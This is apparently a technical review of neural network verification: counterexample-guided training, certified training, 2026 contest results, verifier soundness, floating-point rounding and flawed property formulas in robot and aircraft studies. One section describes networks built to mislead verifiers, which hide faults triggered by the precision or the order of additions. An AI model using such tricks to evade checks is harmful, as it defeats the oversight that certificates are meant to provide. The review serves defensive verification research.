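| 2 m | 1 | 5 of 5 | 4.8 | 1.9 hours |
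| 3 m | 1 | 2 of 5 | 2.5 | 1.8 hours |
| 3 m | 2 | 5 of 5 | 4.4 | 2.6 hours |
| 8 m | 4 | 5 of 5 | 3.2 | 6.3 hours |
| 11 m | 5 | 5 of 5 | 2.6 | 7.7 hours |

The loop needed few rounds, but each was long. For the 2-metre region, a round averaged 24 minutes, compared with a few seconds for Muraro's aircraft networks. Mandal and colleagues trained until the loss reached zero before every check, so each round involved much more work.

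The total times understate the computation the method needed because, for every stage before the last, they count only the fastest of the five runs. For example, the 11-metre certificate builds on the single-stage certificate for 3 metres, but its total omits that stage's three failed runs, which took up to 12 hours each. Still, dividing the task into stages extended the certified distance to 11 metres, when no single certificate had worked beyond 3.

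### A guarantee added at prediction time

Some properties can be enforced without certifying the trained network. Boetius and colleagues list *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sivaraman, Farnadi and colleagues, 2020) among the methods that alternate between finding and removing violations. A network is monotonic in an input if raising that input never lowers the output. A lender might require a credit score to be monotonic in the applicant's income.

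Sivaraman and colleagues add counterexamples during training, which pushes the network towards monotonic behaviour but does not guarantee it. At prediction time, a solver uses counterexamples to correct the network's output, which guarantees monotonicity.

Suppose the network gives a score of 5 at an income of 20 and 4 at an income of 30. For an applicant with an income of 30, the solver can find the highest score at any income up to 30, with the other inputs unchanged, and return that score, which is at least 5, instead of 4. A higher income only widens the range the solver searches, so the returned score can never fall as income rises.

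The guarantee therefore applies to the network together with the solver; the network alone may still produce non-monotonic scores. Each prediction also requires a search, whereas a network certified in the usual way needs no further checks in use.

### Training on the verifier's bounds

In the loops described so far, the training loss depends on the network's output at individual points. Certified training instead uses the verifier's bounds on whole regions. As Li and colleagues explain, α,β-CROWN proves that a function F is positive on a box by finding a linear function that never exceeds F there and checking that the linear function's lowest value on the box is positive. If the linear function is 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 and both inputs lie between 0 and 1, its lowest value is −2, at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, so the verifier's lower bound on F is −2.

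Every step of this calculation is differentiable, so a training program can work out how a small change in each weight would affect the bound. A simple loss for one box is

max(0, m − L)

where L is the lower bound and m is a small positive margin. In the example, with m = 0.1, the loss is 2.1. If training brings the loss to 0 on boxes that cover the whole domain, the bounds already prove the property.

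However, the loss can penalise a network that is already correct. The earlier network y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) satisfies y ≤ 1 for x between −1 and 1, but the simplest bounding method gives an upper limit of 2. Training on that limit would change the network, for instance by halving its outputs, until the method could prove the property. Tighter bounds reduce this effect.

Li and colleagues report a fivefold speed-up for a quadrotor drone controller, but this covers only verification. Certified training also has to compute bounds at every training step, so the speed-up does not show which method was faster overall. It was also measured on a single system, and it is small compared with the differences in verification time between learning rates in the robot study.

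### Two improvements that produced no more certificates

Preciado's experiments of November 2026, among the most carefully matched, test the two remedies from the theory section: dividing by the metric's size and tying the training margin to the verifier's. Preciado tried every combination on one two-variable system, using the same 20 random starts, training limits and 2001 × 2001 grid each time. The table shows how many of each combination's 20 runs ended with a certificate.

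| | Fixed margin | Margin tied to the verifier's |
|---|---|---|
| Not divided by size | 20 | 20 |
| Divided by size | 20 | 19 |

The simplest version succeeded every time, so neither change could have raised the number of successes. The experiment can show that the changes are unnecessary on this problem, but not whether they would help on a harder one. In the top row, the two runs in each pair were identical because the verifier's requirement never exceeded the fixed margin, so only the bottom row tests the tied margin.

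The grid had a much larger effect. On a coarse grid of 121 × 121 points, the version with division by size succeeded in 1 of 20 runs with a fixed margin and in none with the tied margin. Each time the learner met the stricter target, the new metric varied more steeply, so the verifier required a larger margin. The verifier's upper bound on the steepness grew by a factor of up to 9.9 million. The finer grid has 273 times as many points, but checking it took only about five times as long.

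In a separate experiment, a small neural network represented the metric. The loop certified 13 of 20 candidates on a grid of 8001 × 8001 points, but only one of those 13 would have passed on the 2001 × 2001 grid. Comparing success rates between studies therefore means little if their verifiers differ.

### Training with and without counterexamples

Preciado also tested the loop's basic assumption that counterexamples help the learner. The test system was a standard model of two electrical generators that swing in and out of step. One learner received up to 64 new points after every failed check. A second used the same loss but only the original 512 random points, and a third used those points with a different loss, adapted from earlier work. All three had the same network, starting weights, verifier and training limits.

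Judged by number of successful runs, counterexamples made no difference. On the smallest of three regions, the first two learners succeeded in all 20 runs and the third in 18. On the two larger regions, none of them succeeded in any run.

The test had little chance of detecting one, though. On the smallest region, the typical run ended after the first block of training, so its only counterexamples came from the untrained network. Preciado later proved that a fixed matrix chosen by hand also works as a metric on that region. On the larger regions, no learner succeeded within the limits.

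A further check suggests that the counterexamples brought the metrics closer to being valid. Preciado rechecked all the final metrics, without more training, and gave the verifier eight times as many boxes. On the middle region, two metrics from the learner with counterexamples now passed, and none from the other learners did. For most of that learner's remaining metrics, the verifier ran out of budget, whereas the metrics trained on the original points alone already failed a quick test on sample points. Two extra certificates out of 20 are weak evidence, however, and Preciado chose the larger budget after seeing the first results.

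## Tests of the verifiers: scale, wrong answers and rounding

Every certificate described so far depends on the verifier's final answer, which is sometimes wrong. The field's annual contest is a large public test of which networks verifiers can handle and how often they give wrong answers. It has also exposed a problem that careful programming alone cannot fix, which is that most proofs use exact numbers while computers use rounded ones.

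### The 2026 contest

In the main part of the 2026 contest, Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on 3,373 problems involving 467 networks. The table shows how many problems each tool settled correctly and how many of its answers the organisers marked wrong. Some tools skipped whole sets of problems, which lowers the share they settled.

| Tool | Settled correctly | Share of all problems | Marked wrong |
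|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 93.8% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 92.1% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 79.4% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 78.2% | 94 |
| Bright | 2,048 | 60.7% | 0 |
| NNV | 1,991 | 59.0% | 0 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 52.7% | 1 |
| n2v | 1,677 | 49.7% | 0 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 46.2% | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 46.0% | 14 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 40.9% | 58 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 16.6% | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 7.5% | 955 |

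SuperSimple is a deliberately basic entry that runs a quick attack and then computes bounds without splitting the problem, but it settled almost half the problems. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, came second and had no answers marked wrong.

The last column counts both false claims that no counterexample exists and counterexamples that were missing or failed the organisers' check. Most of Agate's total probably comes from bad counterexamples, because a last-minute bug made the ones it reported invalid. The largest set of problems includes 662 that have counterexamples, and the organisers penalised Agate 661 times on that set.

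These percentages are a poor guide to other networks, because the people who propose problems often filter out the easy ones. One of the new sets includes a more systematic measurement. Its author ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each of six image classifiers produced by certified training, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per run. About 5% of the 60,000 runs timed out.

For two of these networks, the timeouts make it impossible to tell which is more robust. α,β-CROWN proved robustness on 66.0% of the pictures for the narrower network and timed out on 6.6%. For the wider one, it proved 60.3% and timed out on 14.3%. The narrower network could therefore be robust on 66.0% to 72.6% of the pictures, and the wider one on 60.3% to 74.6%.

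### Size and difficulty

The largest network in the contest was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and biases). α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in its problem set, some of which allow changes to only a few of the image's 150,528 input values. Another set uses a network with 275 parameters that combines a drone controller with a Lyapunov function. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 problems in that set, but no other tool proved any of the properties.

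The kind of network matters too. Vision transformers process images with the same type of layer that language models use. The two in the contest have at most 76,000 parameters each, but α,β-CROWN settled only 123 of their 200 problems. The other 77 are among the 208 problems it left unanswered.

Large language models in wide use have from billions to more than a trillion parameters, and a trillion is about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 has. The contest includes a set of problems about language, such as recognising when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. In these problems, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with 128 hidden units classifies the list. The proofs cover only this small classifier, not the language model.

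Current tools can easily handle the networks in the two Padua studies. Those networks have fewer hidden units than the ACAS Xu networks, and three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems.

### Why a counterexample is easier to check than a proof

The user can check a reported counterexample by running the network on it, but when a verifier reports that none exists, it usually gives the user nothing to check. That result also depends on the verifier ruling out every branch of its search, so a mistake on one branch can hide a counterexample.

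When a verifier reuses results from earlier searches, one mistake can affect several searches. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, speed up Marabou by a factor of up to 1.9 by recording the combinations of on and off units it has ruled out and reusing them for narrower questions about the same network. They prove that this is sound, but if a bug made Marabou record a combination that is in fact possible, every later search that used the record would skip that combination.

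The contest's rules reflect this asymmetry. When two tools disagree about whether a counterexample exists, the organisers side with the tool that claims one only if it supplies a counterexample that passes their check. Otherwise, they credit the tool that found none. A tool that wrongly reports that none exists therefore loses points only if a competitor finds a real counterexample, so the tools may have produced more false proofs than the contest detected.

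On the vision transformer problems, ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, 77 more than α,β-CROWN could prove, and received full marks. This is hard to believe, because on two larger image classifiers ACT proved 35 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 127. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer problems, had removed the pictures for which a strong attack found a counterexample, and warns that the set may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers.

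SobolBox, which samples inputs instead of computing proofs, also received credit for 204 answers of "none exists". On a set of 21 image-generation problems, it received credit for nine, while no tool that computes proofs received credit for more than eight.

### Tests with known answers

Developers can learn more about a verifier from problems whose answers they already know. One set in the contest uses 100 random 3-SAT problems, half with a solution and half without. Its author turns each problem into a network, much as in the proof that verification is NP-complete. A second output is positive unless every input is exactly 0 or 1, which rules out false solutions such as 1/2. Four tools answered all 100 correctly, CORA made one error, and SuperSimple made 14.

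SoundnessBench, also from the α,β-CROWN team, hides counterexamples where standard attacks are unlikely to find them. These counterexamples are known in advance, so they show when a verifier wrongly answers "none exists". The 2026 version has 60 problems. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, proved 14 properties and gave one wrong answer, its only one in the contest. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers. SuperSimple's attack found none of the hidden counterexamples.

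ACT includes a test that requires no known answers. It runs the network on sample inputs and checks that each hidden unit's value lies within the bounds the verifier calculated. A value outside the bounds proves the verifier made an error. But a verifier that passes all these tests may still contain a bug that they don't trigger.

### Rounding

Computers usually store a network's numbers in *floating point*, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The common single-precision format keeps 24 binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216, but the next number it can represent is 16,777,218. If a program adds 1 to 16,777,216, the result rounds back to 16,777,216.

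This can make a certified property false in use. Consider a network with one hidden unit:

N(x) = max(0, x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

In real arithmetic, N(x) = x whenever x is positive, so the property "if 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1, then N(x) > 0" is true, and a sound verifier can certify it. But in single precision, the hidden unit's value rounds to 16,777,216 for every x in this range, so the network outputs 0 and violates the property. In double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits, the property holds.

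The order of additions also affects the result. In single precision, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, but 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 gives 1. A graphics processor divides a long sum among many small units, and the order in which it combines their results can depend on the hardware, the software and the number of inputs it processes at once.

Rounding affected the results of the 2025 contest. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. They therefore scored the contest twice, counting 62 wrong answers when they required an exact violation on their own machine and 495 when they allowed a tolerance of one millionth.

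Both counts used the same networks and the same answers from the tools. The tolerance made more counterexamples acceptable, which turned 433 answers of "none exists" from right to wrong. SobolBox gave 382 of them, but the other 51 came from NNV, CORA, NeuralSAT and PyRAT.

For 2026, Ladner and colleagues required every counterexample to meet the precondition exactly and ran it on a fixed version of the software. If the output broke the postcondition only when a tolerance of 0.0001 was allowed, the tool that submitted the counterexample kept its points, but tools that had answered "none exists" were not penalised. The organisers acknowledge that this makes the scoring repeatable but does not settle which borderline counterexamples are real.

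### Networks built to mislead verifiers

In 2021, two groups built attacks that exploit numerical errors. Jia and Rinard's attack works when the verifier and the running network use different precision. Zombori and colleagues designed a network that triggers numerical errors in the verifier's solver, so the verifier misses a hidden fault.

In 2025, Szász and colleagues showed that a verifier can be wrong about a running network even if it is right about the network in real arithmetic. They started with a handwritten-digit classifier that was 98.11% accurate and added a few units that detect how the computer calculates. The network either works normally or gives wrong labels, depending on the result of a sum like the one above.

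One of these networks was 98.11% accurate when PyTorch ran it on a graphics processor ten pictures at a time. Its accuracy fell to 0.11% when PyTorch ran it one picture at a time, with the same processor, weights and pictures.

Szász and colleagues then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations on the first 100 test pictures. A verifier passed if it certified none of them. The table shows the results for three networks that react to the order of additions and for networks that react to precision.

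| What triggers the wrong labels | Configurations that passed |
|---|---|
| Order of additions, easiest version for verifiers | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder version | 4 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest version | 0 of 10 |
| Precision | 0 of 10 |

The hardest version adds 512 ones, then a number ω so large that ω + 1 rounds to ω, and then subtracts ω. A verifier that adds in this order gets exactly 512. If a computer starts with ω, each 1 is lost to rounding, and subtracting ω leaves 0. The verifier's answer is correct for real arithmetic and for its own order of additions, but not for every order a computer might use. This version demonstrates a gap in the proof, but none of the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried triggered it.

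An ordinary network is unlikely to contain such a sum by accident, so these tests are most relevant to networks from an untrusted supplier. For honestly trained networks, the bigger concern is a property that holds only narrowly. The CEGIS loop may make this more common, because counterexample repair sets the new label exactly at the limit of what the property allows.

### Outward rounding and safety margins

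*Outward rounding* guards against rounding errors in the verifier. The verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the true value always stays between them. With three decimal places, it would place 2/3 between 0.666 and 0.667, and the sum of three such numbers, which is exactly 2, between 1.998 and 2.001.

Preciado uses this method to certify contraction metrics. The verifier treats the stored parameters as exact, calculates polynomial coefficients as exact fractions and rounds the results of the remaining steps outwards. It certifies a metric only if the required inequality still holds at every grid point after rounding. Rounding can therefore cause it to reject a valid metric but not to accept an invalid one.

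Outward rounding also covers the running network if the verifier adds numbers in exactly the same order and at the same precision. Szász and colleagues prove that it may not cover other orders, and that sorting the numbers first does not solve the problem. They suspect that finding the order with the lowest or highest result is NP-hard.

A verifier can avoid that search by requiring a safety margin. A standard result in numerical analysis limits the error of a sum of n numbers in single precision, whatever the order:

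error ≤ (n − 1) · 2⁻²⁴ · (|a₁| + … + |aₙ|)

Adding 100 numbers between −1 and 1 in 32-bit floating point gives a rounding error of at most about 0.0006. For 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216, the limit on the error is about 4, so a verifier that allowed for this error could not assume the answer is exactly 1.

A margin for a whole network must also cover the rounding of each multiplication and the way later layers enlarge earlier errors. To certify N(x) ≤ 0 for the running network, the verifier proves N(x) ≤ −δ in real arithmetic, where δ is the largest possible total error. If δ is large, the verifier may reject a network that is safe in practice. Calculating δ assumes that the verifier's developers know what precision the computer will use.

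### Proofs that a small program can check

Verifiers such as Marabou can record machine-checkable proofs, which, unlike either remedy, protect against ordinary bugs in the verifier. These proofs rely on *Farkas's lemma*, which guarantees that if a list of linear inequalities has no solution, multiplying them by suitable non-negative numbers and adding them up gives an impossible statement, such as −1 ≥ 0.

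A short proof of this kind shows that the small network from the earlier sections satisfies the property "if −2 ≤ x ≤ 0, then N(x) ≤ 0". As before, N(x) = 2 − u + 5v, where u and v are the outputs of the network's two hidden units. The proof assumes that a counterexample exists and considers two cases.

| Case | Inequality | Reason | Multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| v is on | −3x − 7 ≥ 0 | The unit is on | 1 |
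| v is on | x + 2 ≥ 0 | Precondition | 3 |
| v is off | 2 − u + 5v ≥ 0 | A counterexample has a positive output | 1 |
| v is off | u − 2x − 8 ≥ 0 | A ReLU's output is at least its input | 1 |
| v is off | x + 2 ≥ 0 | Precondition | 2 |
| v is off | −v ≥ 0 | The unit is off | 5 |

If v is on, the sum is (−3x − 7) + 3(x + 2) ≥ 0, which simplifies to −1 ≥ 0. If v is off, x, u and v all cancel and the sum is −2 ≥ 0. Both are impossible, so there is no counterexample. The proof does not require separate cases for u being on or off.

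The checker has four things to confirm:

- every inequality comes from the network, the property or the case
- no multiplier is negative
- the variables cancel and leave an impossible statement
- the cases cover every possibility

The check doesn't need to search, and it can use exact fractions. The verifier can find the multipliers with fast, rounded arithmetic, because a wrong multiplier would make the check fail rather than produce a false certificate.

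Real proofs are much longer. Reluplex needed about 37,000 splits on average for one ACAS Xu property, which would give a proof about 37,000 cases. If each case had one multiplier for each of the network's 300 hidden units, the proof would contain about 11 million numbers. To save time in a CEGIS loop, the user can run the rounds without recording proofs, then verify the final network again with recording on.

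Contest entrants don't have to supply such proofs. The reports for 2025 and 2026 both describe requiring them as a longer-term goal.

Even with a checked proof, the user still has to trust the checker, the computer it runs on, and the program that translates the network and the property into inequalities. Translation is a source of error. Ladner and colleagues report that the contest's old file format for properties had no precise grammar, so each team wrote its own program to read it, and the programs differed subtly. A new version, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and shared programs for reading it.

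A checked proof also does not account for rounding when the network runs. Let h be the hidden unit's output in the network that adds and subtracts 16,777,216. A counterexample would have to satisfy h − x − 16,777,216 ≥ 0, 16,777,216 − h ≥ 0 and x − 0.5 ≥ 0. These add up to −0.5 ≥ 0, which is false, so the proof is correct and any checker would accept it. In single precision, the network still breaks the property at every input.

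### Networks that calculate exactly

One way to close this gap is to use networks that avoid unpredictable rounding. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which limits each rounding error by keeping a fixed number of digits after the point. Whole numbers are simpler still, because their sum is the same in any order as long as it fits in the computer's format.

*Binarised* networks take this furthest. In a fully binarised network, every weight and every unit's output is +1 or −1. Each unit adds up +1s and −1s and compares the total with a threshold. A true-or-false formula can represent this calculation exactly, so a solver's proof about the formula also applies to the running network.

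*Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) combines this exactness with checked proofs. It presents a solver that handles the units of binarised networks directly, a checker for the solver's proofs, and a tool that estimates how many inputs satisfy a given condition. The tool could be used to estimate how common counterexamples are. In the table, "certified" means that a checker confirmed the answer.

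| Type of question | Certified by the new method | Certified by the best earlier method | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an input of this kind exist? | 99% | 62% | 9 times |
| About how many such inputs are there? | 86% | 4% | 218 times |

The speed-up for the existence questions is relative to earlier methods that also produced checked proofs, so it does not measure how much time the proofs add.

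Binarised networks can be less accurate, and they are hard for general-purpose verifiers to check. The 2026 contest included three that recognise traffic signs. The only one with no real-valued parameters classified 81.5% of German signs correctly, compared with 95.3% and 96.5% for the other two, although it also used smaller images. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 robustness properties in this set, and no tool proved any of the other nine.

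## Reading the properties: what the certified formulas require and leave out

A certificate shows only that the network satisfies a formula, even when the arithmetic is exact and the proof has been checked. That formula usually translates a sentence about a robot or an aircraft. In the two Padua studies, several formulas require more or less than the accompanying sentences suggest, and some may describe the wrong situation.

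### Mopping near a child

The robot network takes 28 scaled inputs, x₁ to x₂₈, and produces eight scores, y₁ to y₈. Input x₂₃ is the distance to the closest child, and y₂ is the score for mopping. Zavatteri and colleagues state the child rule, P1, in words: if a child is within 0.6 metres, mopping must be the least suitable action. As a formula, it is

(0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 for every i) ∧ x₂₃ ≤ 0.1 ⇒ (y₂ ≤ yᵢ for every i)

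The sign ≤ permits ties, so a network that scores every action at 0.5 in every scene passes. If the robot performs the highest-scoring action and breaks ties at random, it will mop beside a child one time in eight.

Requiring mopping to score at least 0.05 below the other actions would rule out ties, but a useless network that always scores mopping at 0 and every other action at 1 would still pass. The certificate therefore gives no information about whether the network has learned anything, which only test data can show.

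P1 also leaves out how the robot uses the scores. If the robot performed every action that scored above 0.7, a network could give all eight actions 0.9 near a child and still pass the check, even though the robot would then mop near the child.

### Mopping near a person or an animal

The comparison rule, P2, concerns x₉, the distance to the closest person, and x₂₅, the distance to the closest animal. The mopping score near a person must not exceed the mopping score "in all possible scenarios" with an animal nearby. As explained earlier, Zavatteri and colleagues use a second copy of the network for the second scene. With x′ and y′ for its inputs and outputs, and all inputs again between 0 and 1, the rule is

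x₉ ≤ 0.1 ∧ x′₂₅ ≤ 0.1 ⇒ y₂ ≤ y′₂

A network with constant scores satisfies this too.

The formula allows a person and an animal to be near in the same scene. For any two such scenes p and q, P2 requires the mopping score in p to be no higher than in q. It also requires the score in q to be no higher than in p, because either scene can be the first one in the formula. The two scores must therefore be equal.

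So mopping must receive the same score in *every* scene with both a person and an animal nearby, whether the room holds one person or nine. This score is also the highest that mopping may receive when a person is near and the lowest it may receive when an animal is near. The formula is a faithful translation because the words "all possible scenarios" imply these requirements, but few readers would expect them from the sentence.

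The structure of a ReLU network makes the effect stronger. On one flat piece of the network, an input affects a score through paths of units that are on, and each path contributes the product of its weights. With trained weights, these contributions almost never cancel exactly, so the mopping score can be constant on a piece only if there are no such paths. This happens when every unit in some layer is off, and then none of the eight scores can respond to the inputs. A network that satisfies P2 exactly will therefore almost certainly give the same eight scores in every scene with a person and an animal nearby.

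Gurobi's tolerance allows tiny differences, but the easiest network to certify for P2 is still one that gives the same output for every input. This supports the earlier inference that several certified networks, including one that passed after only 14 new training pairs, have nearly constant outputs.

A better formula would compare scenes that differ only in who is near. The first scene would have a person within the threshold and the animal outside it, the second would have the reverse, and the other 26 inputs would be equal. This formula still needs two copies of the network, but the two scenes can't swap places, so the formula does not force the score to be constant.

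### Rules that the data break

The human ratings often break the rules where they apply. But P1 applies to only 2% of the data and P2 to about 5.5%, so the overall violation rates reported by Zavatteri and colleagues are just 1.5% and 2.7%. An overall pass rate above 97% is therefore weak evidence of how people rate mopping when a child or person is near.

The figure for P2 is also hard to interpret. A single data point cannot violate a rule about pairs of scenes, and the paper does not explain what the researchers compared each point with. One very low rating for mopping near an animal would make every higher rating for mopping near a person a violation.

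Certification makes the network follow the rule where the raters did not. That may be what the designer wants, since a safety rule can rightly override popular opinion, but the proof provides no evidence that the rule is better than the ratings.

### What 0.1 means in metres

The formulas for P1 and P2 use 0.1 for each distance, which Zavatteri and colleagues describe as the normalised value of 0.6 metres. They do not give the scaling formula, but they publish the ranges, which are 0.4 to 6 metres for children and animals and 0.3 to 5 metres for people. The table shows what 0.1 would mean under two common scaling methods.

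| Scaling method | 0.1 for a child or animal | 0.1 for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the maximum | 0.60 m | 0.50 m |
| Map the minimum to 0 and the maximum to 1 | 0.96 m | 0.77 m |

Neither method gives 0.6 metres for all three. If the researchers divided by the maximum, P2 doesn't cover a person 0.55 metres away, and its threshold for people should have been 0.12. If they used the other method, the certificates cover more scenes than the sentences require. The code that scales the data would show which method they used.

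Absent children and animals have a scaled distance of 1, the same as the farthest ones. This is sensible for these rules because a value of 0 would make P1 apply in every room without children.

The formulas also cover scenes that cannot occur. Sixteen of the 28 inputs are whole numbers in the original data, such as the number of animals or whether music is playing, but the formulas let them take any value between 0 and 1 after scaling. A counterexample can therefore have a fractional number of animals. It can also combine an animal count of zero with an animal within reach, because the formulas place no constraints between inputs.

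This does not weaken the certificates, because a proof for all these inputs includes the possible ones. But the loop may spend rounds on impossible scenes and train the network on them. Gurobi can handle whole-number variables, so the researchers could have excluded fractional animals, though that would have changed the search problem.

### Writing the property in ordinary units

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) uses the term *embedding gap* for the gap between quantities people understand, such as metres, and the numbers a network receives. It proposes that specifications include the conversion in both directions, so the user can state the property in the original units.

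*Vehicle* (2024) describes a language that does this. In its example, a car's controller receives the current and previous readings of the car's position, each between −4 and 4 metres. The specification defines the scaling as (x + 4)/8 and states the safety rule for readings between −3.25 and 3.25 metres, so the user doesn't have to work out that 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625. If P2 were written this way, a single limit of 0.6 metres would produce the right scaled value for both people and animals, provided the scaling functions were correct.

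*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* explains that a Vehicle user can train and verify a network with one specification and then export that specification to a theorem prover. The user doesn't have to write the property separately for each tool and risk an error each time.

*The CAISAR Platform* (2025) uses a similar method on ACAS Xu. CAISAR reads the scaling from the specification and builds it into the network file, so the user can state the property in the original units. With the verifier PyRAT, this did not change the verdict on any of the properties.

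*Vancomycert* (2026) uses Vehicle for a network in a drug-delivery system. Its specification defines the range of clinically viable patients in realistic units and scales the inputs before passing them to the network. The scaling values come from the data and reach Vehicle in separate files, so the wrong file could still produce the wrong property. A clearer language also would not have prevented P2's hidden requirement, which has nothing to do with units.

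### The aircraft properties as printed

Muraro selected and adapted properties from *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, the paper that introduced ReluVal. The ACAS Xu networks recommend the advice with the lowest score, while the HorizontalCAS networks recommend the one with the highest. Muraro therefore replaced "minimal" with "maximal" in the formulas, which would otherwise have required the worst advice.

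Other differences look like mistakes. Angles are in radians, and positive bearings are on the left.

| Property | Printed in the thesis | Expected | Effect if Marabou checked the printed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft directly ahead | Bearing from 0.06 to 0.06 | −0.06 to 0.06 | Covers one bearing, 3.4° to the left, and not straight ahead |
| Near, approaching from the left | Heading from 3.141592 to 3.146592 | −3.141592 to −3.136592 | Almost all of the interval is outside the network's input range |
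| Far away on the left or right | Distance up to 60,760 feet | At most 56,000 feet, the limit of HorizontalCAS | Covers distances the system does not use |
| Nearby, after "weak left" | Strong right in the description, strong left in the formula | Strong right | Requires a turn towards the other aircraft |

The first two expected ranges are those in the ReluVal paper, and the Reluplex study used the same ones.

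The heading problem affects seven of the eight properties. Headings of 180.2° and −179.8° are physically the same, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range, and the network need not produce the same output for both. A certificate for headings just above 180° would therefore not cover the same aircraft when the system represents its heading as just above −180°.

The printed text does not show whether these are misprints or the properties Marabou verified. The certificates refer to the definitions in Muraro's published code, so anyone relying on the certificates needs to check those definitions.

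The experiments provide a little evidence about the opposite turns. The "weak left" rule and its "weak right" counterpart took almost the same number of rounds, as one would expect if the formulas were mirror images. The loop also ended, which suggests that the repair step and the verifier used the same postcondition, though both could have contained the same mistake. If one had required strong left and the other strong right, each repair would have trained the network to fail the next check.

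The rules for nearby aircraft on the left and on the right are not exact mirror images either. A reflection should reverse the sign of both the bearing and the heading, but the thesis reverses only the bearing. This may partly explain why 39 networks failed the first check for one rule and five failed it for the other.

### Correct numbers in a different system

A correctly copied range can have a different meaning in the new system. In the ReluVal version of the rule for an aircraft directly ahead, both aircraft fly at 960 feet per second or more, so at 1,500 to 1,800 feet they are less than a second from collision. HorizontalCAS fixes their speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second, so the same distances leave about 4 to 5 seconds.

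The rules for a nearby aircraft after "weak left" or "weak right" cover even more questionable situations. They require a strong turn when an aircraft with nearly the opposite heading is 2,000 to 5,000 feet away and at least 40° to one side, even if it is directly behind. In almost two thirds of that range of bearings, the angle is more than 90°, so the other aircraft has already passed and is moving away.

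Even aircraft that are still approaching each other have little reason to turn strongly. At 2,000 feet and a bearing of 40°, two aircraft that continue straight pass about 1,280 feet apart, and in every other case these rules cover, they pass at least that far apart. HorizontalCAS defines a near midair collision as a horizontal distance below 500 feet and a vertical distance below 100 feet. The standard ACAS Xu version of the "weak right" rule covers only bearings of 8° to 23° to the right, where the aircraft could pass less than 300 feet apart.

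This calculation leaves out later turns and the safety margins built into the lookup table, but it plausibly explains why the table often conflicts with these two rules. Repairing a network until it satisfies the rules may make its advice worse.

The properties also apply to only a small part of the input space, and any advice satisfies them elsewhere. With the heading signs corrected, the rule for an aircraft near on the left applies to about one part in 15 million of the input space by volume. It covers distances from 250 to 400 feet, a range that an approaching aircraft crosses in about 0.4 seconds. Together, the six rules that Muraro certified apply to about 0.05% of the input space, mainly because all of them require a nearly opposite heading.

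### Checks before training starts

Some of these faults can be found with short queries before anyone trains a network.

| Possible fault | Check |
|---|---|
| Empty precondition | Ask a solver for any input that meets the precondition, without including the network |
| Wrong units or range | Convert the limits back to ordinary units and compare them with the range of each input |
| Trivial satisfaction | Test whether a network with constant outputs passes |
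| Conflicting properties | Look for an input that meets several preconditions but has no output that meets all the postconditions |
| Wrong postcondition | Write down one output that should pass and one that should fail, and evaluate the formula on both |
| Hidden consequence of comparing two scenes | Swap the scenes and ask whether both versions apply |

The first check would catch "0.06 ≤ bearing ≤ −0.06". No input can meet that condition, so every network would satisfy the property. The check would miss "0.06 ≤ bearing ≤ 0.06", because one bearing meets that condition. The user also has to look at the width of each range.

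Muraro avoids conflicts by considering only "independent" properties, meaning that no input meets the preconditions of two of them. The printed rules don't quite satisfy this condition. An aircraft 45,000 feet away and 50° to the left falls under both the rule for aircraft far away on the left and the rule for those far away that may be in front. The overlap is harmless because both rules require "clear of conflict", so independence is stricter than necessary. Zavatteri and colleagues point out in their follow-up paper that a real system would have to satisfy many requirements, so avoiding all overlap would become difficult.

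Several properties together can rule out trivial networks. A network that gave all five pieces of advice the same score would satisfy every rule that requires some advice to have the highest score. But it would break the rule for an aircraft directly ahead, which forbids "clear of conflict" from having the highest score. So no constant network can satisfy Muraro's six combined rules, although one can satisfy P1 and P2.

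The specification in *Vancomycert* includes a proof that the network's output is never negative, even though the network's construction already guarantees this. The theorem prover Rocq needs this fact, and including it keeps the specification valid for other networks.

### Counterexamples that people would accept

Another way to test a property is to look at its counterexamples. *From Counterexamples to Confidence* (Afzal, 2026) examines local robustness, which requires a slightly altered picture to keep its label. In one example, the original picture is a badly written 0, and the altered one also looks like a 6. The network answers 6, which violates the property, but a person might give the same answer. Afzal calls such a counterexample a *false positive*.

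To estimate how common false counterexamples are, Afzal ran α,β-CROWN on 993 pictures of handwritten digits with one small network and found 695 counterexamples. Nine other classifiers then labelled the altered pictures. Afzal counted a counterexample as false if at least three of them agreed with the network's answer, and 48 (6.9%) were false by this measure. A similar test on 615 counterexamples from a network that recognises objects and animals found 12 false ones (1.95%).

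Checking by hand found more false counterexamples. Of the 48 digit counterexamples marked as false, 13 were genuine, but 44 of the other 647 were false, so the corrected total is 79 of 695, or 11.4%. The thesis gives 12.86%, which is inconsistent with its own figure of 88.63% for genuine counterexamples. For the second network, the corrected total is 35 of 615, or 5.7%. These judgements depend on what one person considers a reasonable label, and they cover only one network for each kind of picture.

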